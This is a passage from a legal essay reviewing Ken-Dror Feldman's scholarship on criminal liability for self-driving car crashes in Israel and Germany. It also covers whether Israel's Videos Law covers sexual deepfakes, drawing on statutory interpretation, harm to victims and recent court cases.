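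Gless and colleagues argue that a car's unpredictability does not excuse its maker. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are wild, because their wildness is the reason for keeping them in. Similarly, a company that sells a car it cannot fully predict has to test it thoroughly, monitor reports from customers, warn them of dangers, and recall the car or stop selling it if necessary. Under German law, a company's managers could commit a crime by failing to do these things even if putting the car on the market was legal.

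They also want to limit criminal responsibility. In 2014, 3,377 people died on German roads, mostly because of human failings, and self-driving cars might reduce that number. If a company has taken reasonable measures and the car still does something unexpected, they would treat the death as a risk that society has accepted. "Everything possible", taken literally, is a much higher standard than reasonable measures, since a manufacturer could always test for another year. Ken-Dror Feldman does not say how much testing is enough.

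Bo considers only individual programmers, and argues that they should be responsible for risks that they could foresee and that it was their job to prevent. A programmer who designs a faulty object-recognition system may be liable, but probably not for the mistakes of whoever labelled the data, or for a pedestrian who unforeseeably slips and falls in front of the car. This approach fits the way companies build cars better than Ken-Dror Feldman's single "software company" does. But if each employee's job is small enough, preventing the crash may have been nobody's job. Prosecuting the company, as Ken-Dror Feldman suggests, is one way to address this problem.

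### Driverless cars in Israel and Germany

In 2019, Ken-Dror Feldman wrote that "Stage 5 autonomous vehicles are just around the corner". More than seven years later, companies and regulators are still working mainly on level 4, in which cars drive themselves on certain routes or in certain areas. She expected level 5 too soon, but she was right that the law needed an answer on criminal responsibility before it arrived.

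Israel passed a law early, in March 2022, when the Knesset amended the Traffic Ordinance to allow trials of autonomous vehicles, including with paying passengers, as Savir (2022) reported in *Knesset Fixes Law to Enable Experiments in Autonomous Vehicles on Israeli Roads*. The operator needs a permit from the transport ministry, but the car does not need a safety driver. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, planned to launch robotaxis in Tel Aviv that year, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Israeli law green-lights driverless cars*. By June 2026, it was planning to start a robotaxi service in 2027, but Israelis would still have to rely on human drivers, according to the car news site iCar.

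Israeli ministries have worked on general rules for over five years but have not yet put them in place. Globes reported in August 2026 that transport officials expected the rules, based on the new UN regulation, to take effect in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, a state road company is preparing a tender for a shuttle trial in the Golan Heights. The shuttles will first run with a control driver and later without one. Under Ken-Dror Feldman's scheme, the control driver would be the first suspect if a shuttle killed someone, so the later stage would lack that suspect.

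Germany is further ahead. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Navigating the future*, it legalised level 3 cars in 2017 and has since passed an act that allows cars to operate with no driver and defines the main responsibilities of those involved. In June 2026 the Israeli firm Autobrains launched a robotaxi pilot in Munich with Uber and Nvidia, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israeli AI firm launches robotaxis in Munich powered by Nvidia and Uber*.

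Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is only a level 2 system, so the driver must stay alert (Zuckerman, 2026, *Tesla wins German approval for Full Self-Driving system, bringing Israel closer*). Germany dropped its objections in October 2026, but the European Union put off its final approval again in November, according to iCar. Ken-Dror Feldman's analysis starts at level 3, but her reason for holding an alert driver responsible applies at least as strongly to Tesla's system, because the driver is still supposed to be watching the road.

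## Sexual deepfakes and Israel's Videos Law

When a man publishes a fake sexual video of a former partner, the suspect is obvious, unlike with self-driving cars, and the question is whether an older law covers what he did. Ken-Dror Feldman, Nahon and colleagues (2023) argue in *זיוף, זיוף עמוק (Deep-Fake), חוק הסרטונים ועקרון הפרשנות המצמצמת* ("Fakes, deepfakes, the Videos Law and the principle of narrow interpretation") that Israel's Videos Law does.

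"Videos Law" is the popular name for section 3(a)(5a) of the Prevention of Sexual Harassment Law, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a person without consent. The Knesset added the section in January 2014, almost four years before deepfakes became known. In an article in the law review *Hamishpat*, Ken-Dror Feldman and three co-authors write that they think the section covers deepfakes anyway, and that the obvious alternative, the Privacy Protection Law of 1981, is not enough by itself. The article came out of her deepfake fellowship. Her co-authors are her two supervisors, Karine Nahon and Ran Gilad-Bachrach, and Vardit Avidan, a lawyer who heads Haifa's legal feminism clinic.

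### How deepfakes differ from older fakes

One leading technique for making deepfakes is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and other researchers introduced in 2014. It trains two algorithms against each other. One generates new pictures based on a collection of, say, photographs of faces, and the other classifies pictures as real or fake. Every fake that the second algorithm detects helps improve the first, until neither the second algorithm nor most people can tell the difference. Many newer image generators instead use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

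In December 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" showed that AI could fake videos, and a month later an app let people with little technical knowledge do the same. Sexual videos were probably the first deepfakes and are still the most common kind. In October 2019 the firm Deeptrace, later renamed Sensity, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were sexual, and all of those showed women. A year later the firm reported on an app that "undressed" women in ordinary photographs. By the end of July 2020 the app had produced fake nude pictures of about 105,000 women.

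Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues compare deepfakes with authentic sexual videos and with older fakes, such as a head pasted onto someone else's body. They find five differences:

| Feature | Authentic video | Older fake | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fake | Not relevant | Possible | Difficult |
| Consent | Sometimes to filming, usually not to publication | Usually to neither | Usually to neither |
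| Deceiving viewers | No | Depends on the quality | Yes |
| Spread | Normal | Usually wider | Usually wider |
| Ease of making a convincing fake | Not relevant | Takes skill, time and money | Anyone can do it |

Detection seems the most important of these, since viewers who know a video is fake aren't deceived by it. The authors expect any detector to work only for a while, because forgers can use it to train better forgery tools. They also doubt that labels would help much with sexual videos, since someone who wants viewers to believe a video is real won't label it as fake.

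They separate consent to being filmed from consent to publication. A woman who let her partner film her has lost control over whether the video is published. The victim of a deepfake never got to decide whether to be filmed, and usually doesn't know the video exists until other people have seen it.

The claim about spread is weaker. It rests on research about false news, which travels faster than the truth partly because it is more striking. The paper concedes in a footnote that a fake would probably spread no further than an authentic video if it were no more sensational.

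### The harm to victims

The paper's reading of the law depends on showing that a fake does about as much harm as a real video. It describes three kinds of harm, the first of which is psychological and physical. Victims report shame, anxiety and depression. Some attempt suicide, and some are afraid to leave home because strangers contact them with sexual propositions.

The second is harm to sexual privacy, a term borrowed from the American legal scholar Danielle Citron. It means a person's ability to decide who may see their body and know about their intimate life. The third is harm to the victim's livelihood. Employers sometimes dismiss women to protect an organisation's reputation, and women who fear that colleagues will see the images find it harder to look for another job. An employer who can't tell that a video is fake has no reason to react to it differently than to a real one.

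Most of this evidence comes from victims of authentic images. The authors say that no empirical study had yet compared the psychological and physical harm caused by authentic and fake images, so they rely on the similarity between the two situations and on a few accounts by victims of fakes. In one Israeli case, a woman said that the people spreading fake videos of her were raping her soul. Such accounts show that fakes can do grave harm, but they don't show that fakes do more harm than authentic videos, which the authors sometimes suggest. Their claim that fakes put more people at risk is better supported, because someone who never let anyone film her could once be fairly sure that no such video would appear.

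### Why a privacy charge is not enough

Under the Videos Law, the prosecution must prove that the accused published a photograph, film or recording of a person without that person's consent. The material must focus on the person's sexuality, and its publication must be liable to humiliate or degrade them, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove that it did. The 2013 bill that led to the law, *הצעת חוק למניעת הטרדה מינית (תיקון מס' 9)*, used the same wording for the offence. When the Knesset passed the law, Ynetnews reported that the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

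The Privacy Protection Law also forbids publishing a humiliating photograph of someone, and doing so maliciously carries the same maximum sentence of five years in prison. The two laws therefore differ more in how they classify the crime than in how they punish it. A conviction under the Videos Law marks the offender as a sex offender. The law also gives victims the rights that Israel grants victims of sex offences during criminal proceedings, and victims of sexual harassment can sue for compensation without proving damage.

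Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues think a privacy charge alone does not address the sexual part of the injury. They want judges to sentence the publisher of a sexual deepfake as severely as the publisher of a real video.

Privacy law may be a better basis for civil suits. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) uses it to develop a response to intimate fakes under which victims could claim compensation from the people responsible.

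### The argument for acquittal

A defence lawyer would begin with the rule of narrow interpretation in Israel's Penal Law. If a criminal provision has several reasonable readings in light of its purpose, the court must choose the one most lenient to the accused.

The lawyer would then argue that a "recording" can only be of an event that happened. Since "photograph" and "film" appear beside "recording", they too should mean records of real events, and any editing the law mentions should mean editing real footage. On this reading, the law does not cover deepfakes, however much harm they do.

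The lawyer could add that the law refers to a recording "of a person". In a typical fake, only the face is the victim's, and the naked body belongs to somebody else or to nobody, so the video has not exposed the victim's body. Legislators also balanced the offence against freedom of expression without having deepfakes in mind, and perhaps a court should leave it to them to strike a new balance.

A final argument, that a fake can't humiliate anyone because the victim can say it never happened, is poor. A denial does little good if the video looks real, and people with something to hide also deny things.

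### The authors' reply

Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues base their answer mainly on the law's wording. The law defines "photograph, film or recording" to include an "editing or combination" of these, as long as viewers can identify the person. The bill's explanatory notes also mention edited and combined material. Putting one woman's face on another woman's body is a combination of two pictures in the ordinary sense of the word. Israeli criminal law scholars Hadar Dancig-Rosenberg and Roni Rosenberg had already suggested in passing in 2017 that the law covered photographs altered in this way.

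This is the paper's best argument, and it works very well for face swaps and "undressed" photographs. It applies less clearly to a video that an AI model generates from scratch after learning what someone looks like, because the result may not contain any existing picture of that person. The paper treats all deepfakes of real people alike and leaves invented characters who happen to resemble real people for later research.

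The Videos Law uses the words "of a person", but courts have applied it to pictures that did not show the whole person. In 2018 a court in Beersheba convicted a man who had secretly photographed intimate parts of women's bodies. A civil case in 2021 involved a picture of a woman from behind, which showed neither her face nor any intimate part but had a sexual caption. The authors also note that "person" can include a company under Israel's Interpretation Law, but this adds little because the dispute is about what the image has to show.

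They find more support in one of the law's defences. Someone who publishes a sexual image can plead that the public interest justified it, but only if the publication is not false. They argue that the Knesset would have had no reason to exclude false publications from this defence if the offence covered only true ones. But the lawyer for the accused could reply that an authentic photograph can also be a false publication, for example if the caption gives the wrong name, so the defence fits their reading but doesn't prove it.

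Their reply ends with the law's purpose, which they take to be protecting privacy, dignity and reputation. The Supreme Court mentioned the same three interests in March 2021, when it dismissed the appeal of a man who had taken nude photographs from someone's computer and distributed them. The Library of Congress' *Israel* (2021) describes the case. Reputation matters here because a fake can ruin it without showing any part of the victim's real body.

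Israeli jurists disagree about how much a law's purpose should count when judges interpret criminal law. Aharon Barak, a former president of the Supreme Court, would have a judge list the meanings the law's words can have, discard those that don't serve its purpose, and choose the most lenient of the rest. Israeli courts have followed this approach in several cases. The authors think that if the Videos Law's purpose is to protect people from humiliation, only the reading that includes fakes remains, so there is no more lenient one to choose.

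Mordechai Kremnitzer and Boaz Sangero, both criminal law scholars, are stricter. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words, prefer the lenient reading if several are reasonable, and use the law's purpose only to help the accused. Sangero allows a rare exception if this method would leave a law with no content. The authors claim that excluding deepfakes would do that. This is the least convincing step in the article, because a law limited to authentic images would still cover plenty of cases. Under the stricter approach, the authors have to show that the ordinary meaning of "combination" includes deepfakes, and for a face swap that argument should probably succeed.

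They end their legal argument by quoting Esther Hayut, then president of the Supreme Court, from a 2021 case about attempted rape from a distance. Hayut wrote that some new kinds of crime need legislation, while courts can deal with others by suitably interpreting existing law.

### Why making a deepfake is not a crime

The Videos Law punishes publication, so a person who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it private does not commit the offence, but anyone who forwards it may, even if someone else made it. Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues accept this limit because it leaves room for artistic work and private use. They mention, without taking a side, the argument that a deepfake kept private is like a sexual fantasy about someone, which is not a crime. They also leave open whether Israel's ban on possessing obscene material showing minors covers deepfakes.

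They are glad that Israel has no general ban on making deepfakes. Such a ban would help protect elections and national security, but it would also restrict parody, satire, art and teaching materials, as well as films that recreate an actor who died during production. They prefer narrow amendments to address particular harms.

Even an amendment to the Videos Law could backfire. In 2019 California changed its civil law to say expressly that victims of fake sexual videos could sue, but it did not add fakes to its criminal offence, so a defendant there could argue that the legislature wanted only civil suits over fakes. The authors would still like the Knesset to make clear that the Videos Law covers deepfakes, provided that it presents the change as a clarification, because otherwise people who published deepfakes before the amendment might escape conviction as sex offenders.

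### What happened in court

The Knesset's research centre found that police opened 643 files mentioning the Videos Law between 2014 and 2017. Police identified suspects in 369 of those files, and 92% of the suspects were men. Of the victims, 44% were minors. Where the Videos Law was the only offence in the file, just 16% of cases had reached prosecutors or a judicial decision. By March 2018, courts had convicted 17 defendants.

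Those figures are discouraging, although 17 out of 643 is not a true conviction rate, since many of the later cases were probably still open. The figures are also more than eight years old and don't show how many images were fake.

In searches of Nevo, a large Israeli legal database, the last on 25 June 2023, Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues found 55 decisions that cited the section, 18 of them from military courts. Some were separate decisions in the same case, and some mainly concerned other crimes, such as rape. All the decisions that dealt with images concerned authentic ones. The researchers write that nothing in these decisions suggests that the law excludes fakes. That is true but proves little, because the judges did not have to decide whether it does.

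In the nearest case they found, the Magistrate's Court in Petah Tikva in 2015 sentenced a man named Cohen, who had published intimate pictures of women, some taken secretly and others fabricated. For the fakes, he pasted the faces of two girls under 18 onto the bodies of other women, put the pictures on Facebook and tagged the girls. He had done all this before the Videos Law came into force, so the court instead convicted him, on his own confession, of invasion of privacy, defamation and breach of a lawful order.

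On appeal, the defence argued that people who knew one of the victims could see that her picture was fake. The judges did not reduce the sentence in 2016, and they appear to have been influenced by the similar psychological harm that real and fake pictures did to the victims. The case therefore supports the authors' argument on harm and sentencing but has no bearing on the wording of the Videos Law. It also shows that prosecutors can obtain a conviction over fakes without that law. In 2021, after the man had served his sentence, women alleged that he was again publishing fake sexual videos of them, this time made with AI. About 40,000 people reportedly saw the videos.

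### Developments since 2023

Courts have taken the Videos Law seriously in later cases. In *State of Israel v. Ofir Hai Aharon* (Ramla Magistrate's Court, Criminal Case (Ref.) 58123-07-23, 2025), the defendant had run a Telegram group in which members had to share sexual images of young Israeli women without the women's knowledge or consent. He pleaded guilty to many offences under the section and the Privacy Protection Law, and to publishing obscene material showing a minor. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. In May 2026 the Tiberias Magistrate's Court sentenced a couple under the same section, also after a plea bargain.

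The Ramla judge also described people who edit a stranger's photograph to show intimate parts that are not the stranger's, then publish it under the stranger's name. The judge called this "no less serious" than distributing real images. The judge's view of the harm matches that of Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues, but this was a general remark about sentencing, and the court did not rule that the Videos Law covers deepfakes.

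Legislators have considered a more direct solution. *Artificial Intelligence Law in Israel* (Azaria, Brook and colleagues, 2025) reports that Israel had not enacted any legislation on AI by September 2025. It describes a proposal to add deepfake offences to the Penal Code, with up to five years in prison for publishing sexual deepfakes, seven for fraud and ten for influencing elections. The proposal defined a deepfake as content that someone creates or alters digitally, intending to make the forgery hard to recognise, which would leave out an obvious parody. But a separate offence creates the risk that the authors saw in California. Someone prosecuted for a fake published before the new offence took effect could argue that the Knesset would not have needed it if the Videos Law already covered such fakes.

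Election law has moved faster. S. Horowitz & Co's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law* describes a 2026 case in which the Likud party had published a doctored image of the politicians Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid. Although nobody proved that Likud had used AI, Justice Noam Sohlberg ordered the party to remove the image because it looked authentic and broke an existing rule against unfair interference with a rival's campaign. Like Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues, Sohlberg applied an older law to a fake without waiting for a new one. The case is only a partial precedent because he was deciding whether to remove an image, not whether to convict anyone.

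Sohlberg left any general duty to label AI content to the legislature. Rules requiring labels on election material made or edited with AI took effect in July 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site. A Jerusalem Post editorial, *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*, called on the authorities to apply them.

### Anonymity and removal

Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues concede that a criminal conviction may come too late or not at all. The publisher may be anonymous or live abroad, and an investigation can cost more than the state wants to spend. They reply that the publisher is often someone close to the victim, and that police can also pursue anyone who forwards the video under their own name. This helps much less when the publisher is a stranger in another country.

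Even a successful prosecution doesn't take a video off the internet. Victims can ask websites to remove it, or turn to the police's 105 hotline for children or the Israel Internet Association's help centre, but removal is mostly voluntary. The authors want courts to be able to order removal quickly, even if nobody has filed charges, once the authorities have saved a copy as evidence. They would keep this power separate from broader laws that let the state request the removal of online content, which raise transparency problems. Ken-Dror Feldman had criticised that kind of enforcement in earlier work with Elkin-Koren.

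Members of the Knesset have proposed bills on the same problems. A 2024 bill deals with orders to remove online content, and a 2025 bill deals with revealing the identity of online harassers. A 2026 bill would require social networks to act against harmful material.

In its guide *Online Sexual violence*, the Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel advises victims to save screenshots, dates and usernames before anything disappears. It also refers adults to StopNCII, a free tool that turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Pornhub can find and remove copies. Only participating platforms check for the fingerprint, and a new deepfake of the same person would need a new fingerprint.
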